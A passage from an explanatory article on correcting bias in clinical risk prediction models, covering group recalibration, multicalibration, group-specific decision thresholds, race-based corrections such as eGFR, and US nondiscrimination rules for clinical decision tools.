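logit(new score) = c + b × logit(old score).

Here c = −0.63 and b = 0.53 correct both scores. A developer finds the two numbers by fitting a logistic regression with the old log odds as the only input. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* describes this method for a model that predicts falls, and notes that it preserves the original ranking of patients.

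When b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order. If each group gets its own c and b, that holds only within each group, so each group's AUROC stays the same but the ranking across groups changes. In the first example, the patient whose score rose from 5% to 7.7% now ranks above a patient from another group who scored 6%. This matters most when a clinic has a fixed number of places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores. Group-specific correction is contested when the groups are defined by race.

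Fitting the slope as well as the intercept seems worthwhile. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that adjusting both generally worked better than adjusting the intercept alone for a model in use at a large New York health system. In *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, adjusting both brought average predictions and slopes close to their ideal values in African migrants, residents of Soweto and a Swedish cohort. Such agreement is nearly automatic if the same patients are used to fit and test the correction, so results from other patients are stronger evidence. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports such results from Singapore. Pooled Cohort Equations recalibrated by sex and ethnicity improved on the original equations in every group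 of one cohort. In a second cohort, they were still better overall but misestimated risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

### Calibration against equal error rates at the statin thresholds

Agata Foryciarz and colleagues measured how much calibrating a model within subgroups makes error rates less equal, and how much equalizing error rates worsens calibration. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes the study for general readers. The researchers used the records of about 25,600 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running US heart studies. They fitted a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk by standard training, then made two versions to improve fairness. One recalibrated the risk scores with a separate intercept and slope for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The other added a training penalty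 for differences in error rates between these groups at the guideline's risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

Their main measure was calibration at the threshold itself, since an error at a score of 60% makes no difference to a decision taken at 7.5%. They looked at patients whose score sat exactly on a threshold and estimated the risk those patients really had:

| Score | Actual risk, standard training | Actual risk, recalibrated by group | Actual risk, equalized odds penalty |
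|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

A doctor who followed the guideline using the equalized odds model would offer statins to people with a risk of about 4% and treat people with a risk above 40% as if they had only just reached the high-risk category. AUROC would not have revealed this problem, since it was 0.822, against 0.827 with standard training. The penalty did partly equalize false-positive rates, reducing their spread across the four groups at the lower threshold from 0.094 to 0.054.

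Recalibration had the opposite side effect, nearly doubling the spread of false-negative rates across groups at the 7.5% threshold, from 0.020 to 0.038. Foryciarz and colleagues argue that this wider spread is no reason to avoid recalibration, because error rates should differ when event rates do. Their argument holds if the thresholds balance benefit and harm correctly for all four groups, an assumption of the guideline that the study did not test.

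Recalibration by group also failed at the 20% threshold, where predicted risk was right on average across all patients but actual risk diverged between groups. Black men with a score of 20% had an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and 27% after it. This probably happened because the four separate corrections were fitted on only a tenth of the records, about 2,560 people, few of whom had high scores.

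### Multicalibration

Four groups are manageable, but patients belong to many groups at once. A model can be calibrated for women and for Hispanic patients and still be wrong for Hispanic women, if errors in the opposite direction for other women and for Hispanic men cancel theirs out. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks for calibration in every one of a long list of overlapping groups, and at each level of risk within them. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, set out the usual procedure. The developer first makes four choices:

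- the groups, such as every combination of race and gender;
- the risk bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on;
- the tolerance α, which is the largest error to accept;
- the minimum size, below which a group is too small to correct.

Each pairing of a group with a bin is a cell. For each cell, the program compares the average score with the share of patients who had the event. Suppose Hispanic women in the 20–30% bin have an average score of 24% but an event rate of 19%. The gap exceeds a tolerance of 1 percentage point, so the program subtracts 5 points from every score in the cell.

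That correction also lowers the average predicted risk for all women and for all Hispanic patients, and it moves some of these women into the bin below. Cells that were well calibrated before may now be miscalibrated, so the program repeats its checks until it completes a full pass without changing anything. The developer then checks the result on patients whose records were not used in the corrections.

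The process must eventually stop, and it loses little accuracy, because every shift lowers the Brier score on the data used for the corrections. If a cell holds a share m of all patients and the program shifts its scores by Δ, the Brier score on those data falls by mΔ². Each shift is at least α in size, so it lowers the Brier score by at least mα², and the Brier score cannot go below zero. Accuracy and fairness therefore improve together on those data, unlike with a fairness penalty.

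Correcting scores by bin is more likely to change the ranking within a group than adjusting an intercept and slope. After the 5-point shift, a Hispanic woman's score drops from 21% to 16%, which puts her below a Hispanic woman who scored 18% and whose bin needed no correction. *The Effects of Multicalibration on Fairness Violations in Personalized Prediction Models* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, found that multicalibration lowered AUROC for some groups, relative to a generic model that ignored group membership, because the corrections changed the order within the group.

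The thesis also found that, across three clinical data sets, multicalibration succeeded only when the training data had been balanced by group and outcome together and the data used for the corrections kept their natural event rates. Correction data with an artificial event rate move the scores towards the wrong target. On the data set for predicting deaths, random forests did not improve even with the right preparation, because deaths were too rare to show where the scores were off.

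### Errors as a share of the risk

A fixed tolerance allows larger relative errors at low risks than at high ones. La Cava and colleagues give the example of a tolerance of 5 percentage points. A group with a score of 90% may have a true risk of 85%, a relative error of about 6%, while a group with a score of 30% may have a true risk of 25%, a relative error of 20%. The same tolerance would be useless at the scores that matter for statin decisions, since a group with a score of 5% could have a true risk anywhere from 0 to 10%.

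Proportional multicalibration limits the error to a set share of the cell's event rate. With a limit of 10%, the average score may be off by 5 percentage points where half the patients have the event, but only by 0.5 percentage points where 5% do. The program skips cells with very low event rates, where even a small absolute error would keep triggering corrections.

La Cava and colleagues tested ordinary and proportional multicalibration on models that predict which emergency patients a Boston hospital will admit. Admission rates there ranged from 10% for Hispanic women to 48% for American Indian or Alaska Native men, so a fixed error tolerance would protect some groups much less than others. The proportional method cut the worst proportional error in any cell by 40% for logistic regression and 79% for a random forest, while AUROC changed by less than 0.1%. For the random forest, it also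 cut the worst absolute error, the measure used for ordinary multicalibration, by 23%, compared with 19% for the ordinary method.

Even at the best settings, the worst cell was still off by about 11 to 15 percentage points on new patients, although the tolerances in the experiment ranged from 0.1 to 10 points. For logistic regression, ordinary multicalibration typically did best on the absolute measure when it made no corrections. The guarantee applies only to the patients used for the corrections, and in small cells a good part of each correction is noise.

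### Two risk tools in more than a million patients

Multicalibration seems to work best where data are plentiful. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) adapted the algorithm for two established tools, the Pooled Cohort Equations (1,021,041 patients) and FRAX, which estimates fracture risk (1,116,324 patients). They defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both tools were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in a substantial portion of the subgroups.

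Calibration-in-the-large compares a subgroup's average prediction with its observed event rate. The algorithm reduced the variance of this measure across subgroups by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and by 94.3% for FRAX. Because variance is a squared quantity, these percentages somewhat overstate the improvement. The typical distance of a subgroup from the average fell by about 89% and 76%, still far more than any training method has achieved on patient data.

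*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review, gives details that help explain the success. Barda and colleagues fitted the corrections on 70% of the patients, tested them on the other 30%, and corrected only subgroups with at least 5,000 members. All the patients came from populations served by Clalit, an Israeli health-care provider, so the test showed that the corrections work for new patients of the same organisation, but not whether they would work elsewhere.

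In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the earlier study, fitted corrections in one population and tested them in others that differed in place and time, or through migration. They used multiaccuracy, a weaker relative of multicalibration that corrects each group's average error but not its error at each level of risk. Averaged over two experiments, the mean error in subgroup calibration fell by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. Most of the benefit carried over, though the variance fell less than in the earlier study, and the two studies are not directly comparable. The result is encouraging compared with adversarial training, whose gains in true-positive rates for COVID-19 hardly extended beyond Oxford. But neither calibration study shows how long a correction lasts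 before it needs to be redone.

### Emergency admissions at two Boston hospitals

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan et al., 2025) tested how much patients lose when a fairness method considers race and gender separately. The models predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, so that staff could start looking for a bed early. The data covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which treats adults, and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital, with admission rates of 29.5% and 16.3% respectively.

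One arm of the study used multicalibration, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point and a minimum group size of 0.1% of patients. The other used FOMO, the search for patient weights, to maximise balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) and minimise the highest false-negative rate in any group. A false negative here is an admitted patient who the model predicted would go home, and who may wait longer for a bed as a result. In each arm, the researchers compared no correction, a "marginal" version that protected race, ethnicity and gender one at a time, and an "intersectional" version that protected their combinations. They repeated everything 100 times, each time training on a random half of the visits and testing on the other half.

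| Average across intersectional subgroups | No correction | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False-negative rate, adults | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| False-negative rate, children | 0.108 | not given | 0.102 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across the risk bins. Among adults, the marginal version reduced this error half as much as the intersectional version did. Among children, it reduced the error about four fifths as much, so correcting for combinations of attributes mattered less. Correcting for race and ethnicity alone reduced errors more than correcting for gender alone.

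The correction reduced overall performance only slightly. AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected model in both arms and both hospitals. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages positive predictive value over all possible true-positive rates, fell noticeably only in the children's FOMO arm, from 0.67 to 0.64. This loss occurred only at very high thresholds, where the model identifies fewer than half of the children who will be admitted, so it would affect a hospital only if it used the model to flag just the most certain admissions rather than to catch most of them.

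The results for single groups need more caution than their p-values suggest. The largest reported fall in calibration error among adults, from 0.091 to 0.062 for Asian men, rests on about 2,400 visits and looks reliable. For American Indian or Alaska Native men, the false-negative rate fell from 0.218 under the marginal version to 0.206 under the intersectional one, with a p-value of 0.02. La Cava and colleagues' table for the same database shows 82 admissions in this group, so each test half would contain about 41, and the improvement amounts to about half an admission. At the children's hospital, American Indian or Alaska Native patients made only 28 visits. Testing significance across 100 random splits of the same visits shows that a result does not depend on the split, but not that new patients would benefit.

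Calibration error stayed far above the tolerance even in large groups. Black women made about 27,000 of the adult visits, yet their error after intersectional multicalibration was 0.089, nearly nine times the tolerance. Chance can't account for this, and Lett and colleagues do not explain it. Either the corrections stopped early or they did not generalize to new visits. The study also did not test recalibrating the model on all patients together, so some of the improvement over no correction may have come from fixing an error common to all groups. This does not affect the advantage of the intersectional version over the marginal one.

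The admission labels may be biased. Doctors admitted 39% of White adults and 14% of Black adults in these data. Much of that difference may reflect the patients' age or how ill they were, but calibration would also preserve any part that came from unequal treatment.

### How many patients a correction needs

A correction for a small group can easily do more harm than the error it replaces. In the example of the group with an average score of 10% and an event rate of 15%, the multiplier of 1.59 is only an estimate. A standard formula gives the standard error of c as 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of patients and p the event rate. The 95% ranges are:

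| Patients in the group | Events | Range for the multiplier | New score of a patient at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 | 0.75–3.35 | 3.8%–15.0% |
| 200 | 30 | 1.08–2.34 | 5.4%–11.0% |
| 5,000 | 750 | 1.47–1.72 | 7.2%–8.3% |

A sample of 54 patients is too small to show whether scores should go up or down. With 5,000 patients, the minimum Barda and colleagues set, the scores clearly need correcting, but it is still uncertain whether this patient's risk is above or below 7.5%.

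Researchers do work with groups as small as those at the top of the table. *Testing the Transportability of the Psychosis Metabolic Risk Calculator in Canada (Quebec)* re-estimated the effect of race and ethnicity in a calculator for people with psychosis, then recalibrated the calculator. The data included 447 White and 54 Black patients, and between 11 and 18 in each of the four other categories. Calibration improved for the cohort as a whole, but this is little evidence that it improved for the smaller groups. The falls study fitted one correction for all 32,410 patients to avoid overfitting. This avoids noisy corrections for small groups, but it doesn't correct any differences in calibration between groups.

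A minimum group size is a compromise between the two, but it leaves the groups with the least data, where a model is most likely to be wrong, without a correction of their own. They benefit only from corrections to the larger groups they belong to.

### Errors that a group average hides

A model's errors often differ among people of the same race or sex, but recalibrating by those groups assumes that they are the same. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, which used records of millions of people, found that calibration was consistently worse at the extremes of age and in people with certain existing conditions, such as heart failure. A correction applied to all women would leave such errors in place.

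*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tests the program that won a 2020 melanoma detection competition for miscalibration in subgroups. The program did well on the usual fairness check. On 10,982 images, its AUROC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men, and differences between combinations of age and sex were not significant. The paper then applies an audit that doesn't require a list of subgroups. The audit trains extra models to predict where the program's scores are too high or too low, then adds up the actual errors in those cases. If the sum is larger than chance would produce in a calibrated program, at least one subgroup is miscalibrated.

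The skin cancer program failed the audit because it both overestimated and underestimated risk, and overestimates were the bigger problem. Age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors. In the one component network that took age and sex as inputs, age no longer stood out as a source of overestimates, which may mean that the program needed this information. But Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so with thousands of images the test could reject a program for errors too small to matter, and it does not measure their size. The audit also could not show how well the program works for people with dark skin. The second data set recorded skin tone, but only 22 of its 603 images came from people with the fourth of six skin types, and none came from people with the two darkest.

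In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an audit that groups patients into "pockets" with similar values of the features that predict the outcome. The audit forms the pockets on one sample and measures the size of the model's errors on another, with confidence intervals that allow for the number of pockets tested. They applied it to APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to estimate the risk of death, in about 21,000 stays at 40 hospitals. The score predicted 11.0% mortality, but 8.1% of the patients died.

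The obvious repair is to lower everyone's odds by the same factor, about 0.71. Applying that factor to each pocket's average gives a rough idea of what would happen:

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Predicted after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk stays | 5.4% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Moderate-risk stays | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| Mostly ventilated stays | 21.2% | 16.9% | 16.1% |

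The correction would improve predictions for the ventilated patients, remove only about half the error for the low-risk patients, and worsen predictions that were about right for those at moderate risk. A more elaborate curve would not solve this. The low-risk and moderate-risk groups have almost the same average score, but twice as many patients die in one as in the other, and a correction that uses only the score cannot account for that difference. Modenesi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and under a stricter test the low-risk result would hold but the result for ventilated patients would not.

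Examining pockets can also show why a group's scores are off. Modenesi and colleagues audited the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had criticised. They used synthetic records released with the original study and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Overall, the predictions looked excellent, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. In the sickest large pocket, which held a third of the records, the algorithm predicted 0.78 too few conditions, and in the four healthier pockets it predicted 0.19 to 0.72 too many.

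Black patients' scores were lower relative to their illness than White patients' scores, for two reasons. More Black patients were in the sickest pocket (49%, against 33% of White patients), where the score was too low for both races. Within that pocket, the score was too low for Black patients by a further 0.61 conditions. An intercept for race would not separate these problems, because it would raise the scores of all Black patients, including those in healthier pockets where the score was already too high on average. Training a model to predict illness instead of cost worked much better. The audit flagged no pocket for either kind of error, although a small overall gap between the races remained.

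The shortage of data that limits the corrections also limits the audit. In the intensive care data, it could compare Black and White patients in only two pockets of patients, and could not compare Hispanic and White patients at all, because most of the Hispanic patients came from a few hospitals.

### The case against automatic recalibration

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that when a model fails a calibration check, its developer should find out why before recalibrating, because the right response depends on the cause. In their hypothetical example, Hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery, and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Hospital B recalibrates the model and publishes the new version. Most other hospitals would do better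 with the original if Hospital B's grading is unusual, and Hospital B itself should keep the original if it is about to adopt Hospital A's grading method.

Their real examples illustrate this better. A prostate cancer model gave the wrong weight to family history because it came from a trial that asked every participant about family history, whereas doctors in ordinary practice tend to note only striking cases. A model for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, underestimated risk in a hospital's stroke patients because its developers had studied people in the community. Both explanations apply well beyond the clinic where the problem was found. By contrast, researchers have recalibrated the Framingham heart disease score for Japanese American men, Hispanic men, Native American women and Indigenous Australians without asking why it was wrong for them. Swaminathan and colleagues point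 out that changing the intercept for an ethnic group amounts to adding a coefficient for race, which many researchers would reject if someone proposed it openly.

Recalibration is most worrying when treatment has lowered a group's event rate. Suppose a group's true risk without treatment is 8%, and doctors give all its members a drug that prevents a quarter of events. Only 6% have an event, so a model that predicted 8% appears to overestimate risk. Recalibration would lower the scores to 6%, below the old 7.5% treatment threshold, and similar patients in future would not get the drug that had lowered the event rate.

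Automatic rules for recalibration are still common. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, marked two racial groups for recalibration before deployment because their calibration gaps exceeded 2 percentage points. The gap was 2.4 points for the 895 Black patients. If about a tenth of them died, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 2 points nearly one time in 20, and the study did not adjust for the number of groups it checked.

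Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration in principle, and they accept that a hospital may lack the expertise and data to find the cause. Their objection to local recalibration also applies to investigating the cause locally. The United States has about 5,000 hospitals with intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds, and these small hospitals are no better placed to investigate a model than to recalibrate it. A clinic that knows its scores are too low for a large group must also keep treating patients while it looks for the cause. If treatment and biased records are unlikely explanations, and the group has thousands of patients, correcting the scores during the search is probably safer than leaving them alone.

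## Setting different decision thresholds for different groups

A hospital can leave the risk scores unchanged and adjust only the threshold at which it acts. Setting that threshold separately for each group can let the model identify the same share of true cases in every group.

### Finding the same share of cases

Suppose that a clinic follows up every patient with a score of 20% or more. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 100 have the event. The model flags 70 of them in group A but only 55 in group B. To raise group B's figure to 70, the developer ranks its 100 cases by score and puts the threshold just below the 70th, say at 14%. Another 90 patients now reach the threshold. If their scores are accurate and average about 17%, 15 of them have the event:

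| | Group A, threshold 20% | Group B, threshold 20% | Group B, threshold 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 100 | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 130 | 105 | 180 |
| PPV | 35% | 34% | 28% |

Finding the 15 extra cases also produces 75 extra false alarms, or five per case. A clinic that chose a 20% threshold because it would accept up to four false alarms per case found would therefore exceed its limit in group B. This may be a serious problem if follow-up is a biopsy, but not if it is a phone call.

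The clinic could also close the gap by raising group A's threshold until the model finds only 55 cases there, which would be levelling down. A clinic with a fixed number of follow-up places has to lower one threshold and raise the other, so the true-positive rates meet somewhere between 55% and 70%.

The new threshold is also uncertain. With 100 cases in each group, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so thresholds that equalise detection perfectly in past patients may not do so in future ones. The result also depends on the developer's goal in setting the thresholds. In the Arkansas study of low birth weight, separate thresholds raised accuracy for Black births but made the model miss far more of the low-weight babies.

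### Why equalized odds can require a coin toss

With its new threshold, group B has the same true-positive rate as group A but a higher false-positive rate (20% versus 14%). A pair of thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only at a point where the two groups' ROC curves meet, and the curves may not meet at a useful point.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt and colleagues showed that random decisions can solve this problem. For the better-served group, the clinic flags everyone above an upper threshold, nobody below a lower one, and patients in between at random with a fixed probability. They also describe a cruder version that needs only the yes-or-no decisions. In the example, the clinic would cancel 3% of group A's alerts at random and flag 7% of that group's other patients at random. On average, it would lose two cases and gain two, so it would still find 70, but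 false alarms would rise from 130 to 180, matching group B.

Group A's patients get 50 more false alarms with no benefit. Hardt and colleagues see a merit in this arrangement, because the worst-served group now limits how well the whole system can perform, which gives the developer a reason to collect better data on that group. But until the developer does so, patients bear the harm. It would also be hard for a doctor to explain to someone with a 2% risk that they were sent for a test at random.

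Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy. One fixed threshold per group is enough as long as scores vary smoothly. The clinic has to choose at random among patients with the same score only when there are many of them, as in the first section's example.

### Changing only the borderline cases

Reject option classification, which Kamiran and colleagues published in 2012, changes decisions only for patients whose predicted risk is close to the threshold. The developer picks a band around the threshold, for example from 15% to 25% around a threshold of 20%. Inside the band, the program flags every patient from the disadvantaged group and no patient from the other group. The developer uses data from past patients to find the band width that brings the chosen fairness measure closest to its target.

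For two groups, this amounts to a threshold of 15% for one and 25% for the other. The method is therefore a restricted form of group thresholds, in which both must move by the same amount in opposite directions. It finds more cases in one group partly by finding fewer in the other. The original rationale was that a decision near the threshold could easily have gone either way, which makes sense at a threshold of 50%. It is less convincing at a treatment threshold of 5%, where a borderline patient will very probably not have the event.

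*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* covers a study of predicted health-care costs in which reject option classification improved an average of four fairness measures from 0.15 to 0.09. Because this average combines flagging rates with error rates, we can't tell from it what changed for patients.

### Asthma visits and readmissions in New York

NYC Health + Hospitals, the city's public hospital system, compared the two methods on two models in its electronic record, one predicting acute visits for asthma and the other unplanned readmissions (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*). The team audited both models for differences in false-negative rates by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. It then tried to correct the widest differences, which were by race and ethnicity in the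 asthma model and by insurance in the readmission model.

It set three conditions for success in advance of judging the methods:

- the false-negative rate of every subgroup had to come within 5 percentage points of the comparison group's;
- accuracy could fall by less than 10%;
- the alert rate could change by less than 20%.

Separate thresholds met all three conditions, but reject option classification did not. This may be because reject option classification uses a single band and divides patients only into advantaged and disadvantaged, which cannot suit every category of race and insurance.

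Only the limit on alerts would rule out a model that never flagged anyone, since such a model would have no gap in false-negative rates and, for a rare event, high accuracy. The limit is fairly loose, because a hospital that sends 1,000 alerts a month could send almost 1,200 after the correction and still count it as a success. None of the conditions covers calibration or whether the follow-up helps patients.

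The project is most persuasive as evidence that a hospital with little money can do this work. *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), HIMSS's description of a health technology conference session, reports that the models were commercial products and that the team wrote its own code in R because the documentation of existing tools was sparse and outdated. The team published the code with a playbook for other hospitals. The description presents the code and playbook as the outcome of the project and doesn't mention any use of the new thresholds in patient care.

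### Seven methods compared

Reject option classification did better in a wider comparison. In *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods to logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks. They used four medical data sets (diabetes, heart disease, medical spending and depression), four non-medical ones and some simulated data. They measured the gap in true-positive rates and the equalized odds difference, which they define as the average of the gaps in true- and false-positive rates.

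| Method | How it works | Average result on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Reverses decisions in a band around the threshold | Both gaps narrowed, with little loss of performance |
| Population sensitivity-guided thresholds | Moves a group's threshold until its true-positive rate matches the whole population's | Gaps narrowed somewhat less, with little loss |
| Group-specific threshold adaptation | Searches for thresholds that balance fairness and accuracy | Large reductions in both gaps, with a clear loss |
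| Equalized odds post-processing | Applies the method of Hardt and colleagues | Large reductions in both gaps, with a clear loss |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Adjusts probabilities to equalise false-negative rates only | No change in the true-positive gap, and a wider equalized odds gap |
| Fairness-confusion tensor | Reverses decisions to meet a fairness constraint | Both gaps widened, with a clear loss |
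| Multiaccuracy boost | Corrects scores without using the patient's group | Both gaps narrowed, with a severe loss on medical data |

Dang and colleagues recommend the top two methods, but both call for some caution. Members of the same team had proposed the population sensitivity method a year earlier. Balanced accuracy, one of their two main performance measures, probably overstates the benefit of any method that lowers a threshold. When a disease is rare, a standard threshold of 50% misses most cases, so flagging more patients tends to raise balanced accuracy whether or not it makes the model fairer. The F1-score, which combines the true-positive rate with PPV, fell on average with all seven methods.

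They also recommend calibrated equalized odds when the outcome is very unbalanced and the disadvantaged group is small. Only one of their real data sets, the depression data, fits that description, so this advice needs testing on other data.

In the same study, correcting a model for one attribute often made it less fair for another. In 36% of cases, reject option classification widened the equalized odds gap for an attribute it was not correcting for, and the population sensitivity method did so in 18%. This can happen when, for example, a clinic lowers the threshold for women from 50% to 40%. If the women who score between 40% and 50% are mostly White, most of the newly flagged patients will be White, which can widen a racial gap. Large harmful side effects were more common in the medical data than in the other data.

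This applies to the New York project, which checked four attributes but corrected only one in each model. A hospital that adjusts thresholds by insurance should repeat the whole audit afterwards. It could instead set thresholds for combinations of attributes, but it would have fewer cases for setting each threshold.

### Missed opioid misuse

*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) examined a program that reads clinical notes to find hospital patients who misuse opioids, using the 1,000 records used to develop it and 53,974 from a second health system. The program missed 32% of Black patients with opioid misuse and 17% of White patients with opioid misuse. The Black patients it missed were also sicker than the White patients it missed, with higher predicted risks of readmission and death.

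The review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* describes a study that tested two corrections after training. Race-specific cut-points reduced the gap in false-negative rates from 15 percentage points to 4, and recalibration reduced it to 3. The researchers concluded that recalibration had eliminated the bias, with minimal changes in the other error rates. A small gap remained after either correction, though it may be due to chance. The review also describes a dementia classifier for which separate cut-points brought the groups' error rates closer together without reducing accuracy.

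The similar effects of the two corrections are expected, because raising all of a group's scores flags the same patients as lowering its threshold. In the earlier recalibration example, multiplying a group's odds by 1.59 and keeping the threshold at 7.5% leads to the same decisions as lowering that group's threshold to 4.9%.

Recalibration shifts a group's scores only until they match its observed risk, whereas a developer can shift a group's threshold further, or in the opposite direction, to equalise case-finding rates. In the example with groups A and B, the scores were already accurate, so recalibration would have changed nothing and group B's case-finding rate would have stayed at 55%.

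### Knowing the patient's race when using the model

Using a patient's age or sex to apply either correction is rarely controversial. Using race is harder because it may be missing from the record or recorded wrongly, a patient may belong to more than one category, and some patients would object to a computer treating them differently because of their race. Multiaccuracy boost avoids these problems, but in the comparison by Dang and colleagues it reduced performance on medical data too much to be a good alternative.

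*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of race in clinical formulas to 19th-century measurements of lung capacity, which a plantation doctor used to argue that Black people were biologically suited to slavery. Critics point out that race is a social category and a poor proxy for genes or living conditions. Adjusting for it can make the effects of poverty or pollution look like innate differences. Doctors may also miss lung disease in some Black patients if a low lung capacity counts as normal for them.

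The case for using race is mainly about accuracy. Where race predicts an outcome, leaving it out makes the scores too high for some groups and too low for others, whatever the reason the groups differ. Patients whose risk the model underestimates may then go without treatment. This argument supports recalibration more readily than group thresholds. Recalibration uses race to estimate a patient's risk, and people with the same estimated risk still get the same treatment. If the scores are already accurate, separate thresholds mean that two people at equal risk can get different treatment because of their race. Someone who accepts race as a predictor could reasonably reject this unequal treatment.

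Changing how lung function is assessed can both help and harm the same group. New equations that omit race make Black patients' lungs look less healthy than the old equations did. Horsfall and colleagues cite estimates that the change would shorten the wait for a lung transplant by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and lengthen it by 1.1 days for White and Hispanic candidates. It would also double the number of Black adults eligible for compensation for lung impairment, but more Black applicants would fail the medical test for jobs such as firefighting. In a study of hypothetical lung cancer cases, switching to the new equations cut the share of Black patients surgeons would refer for surgery from 79% to 53%. Most of these figures come from simulations or hypothetical cases rather than observed outcomes.

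### Kidney function with and without race

The best-known example of removing race from a clinical equation is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Older equations raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine.

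An adjustment of that size works like a separate threshold. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when eGFR falls to 20. With the adjustment, a Black patient's unadjusted eGFR had to fall to about 17. A Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18, for example, would have had an adjusted result of 21 and would not have qualified.

In 2021, Inker and colleagues published a new equation without race and compared both versions with direct measurements of kidney function. These were the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

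| | 2009 equation, with race | 2021 equation, without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Other patients | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |

The error stayed about the same size for Black patients but changed direction, and it grew for everyone else. The difference in error between the groups more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.5, so the new equation is less fair than the old one by the standard of calibration within groups.

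Whether changing the equation was a mistake depends on what doctors use the result for. The old error delayed diagnosis and transplants for Black patients, while the new one makes both happen sooner. Many people would prefer the new error when a treatment is scarce and life-saving, especially after decades of the old one. But in drug dosing, an eGFR that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a medicine or withhold it.

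The largest measured benefit so far came from correcting past decisions. US transplant programmes had to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and credit them for the lost time. More than 14,000 candidates had gained an average of about two years by March 2024, the Associated Press reported.

A 2024 review by a US government agency, which Horsfall and colleagues summarise, concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context. An expert panel was more specific. It said that when a doctor and patient use a score to decide together, for instance about a prostate biopsy, the main concern is whether the score is accurate for that patient's group, but that even an accurate score may lead to unfair distribution when it is used to allocate something scarce. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the hardest cases, such as eGFR,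 which serves both purposes.

### What US law requires

US law does not forbid race as an input to a clinical formula, but it does make hospitals responsible for the tools they use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), a hospital must make reasonable efforts to

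- identify the tools it uses that have inputs measuring any of these characteristics;
- mitigate the risk of discrimination from using each of them.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not on how their errors are distributed. PREVENT falls under it despite leaving out race, because it uses age and sex. A hospital that adds race-specific thresholds to a race-blind model would probably bring the model under the duty too. A model that uses none of the listed characteristics may fall outside the duty even if it misses twice as many cases in one group as in another, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The list does not include insurance, which the New York team used to adjust its readmission model.

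Hospitals had to comply with the rule by May 2025. It does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) calls for standardised guidance and more attention to inputs that stand in for race. The American College of Radiology noted that the government had removed several online compliance resources, which made its enforcement plans less clear.

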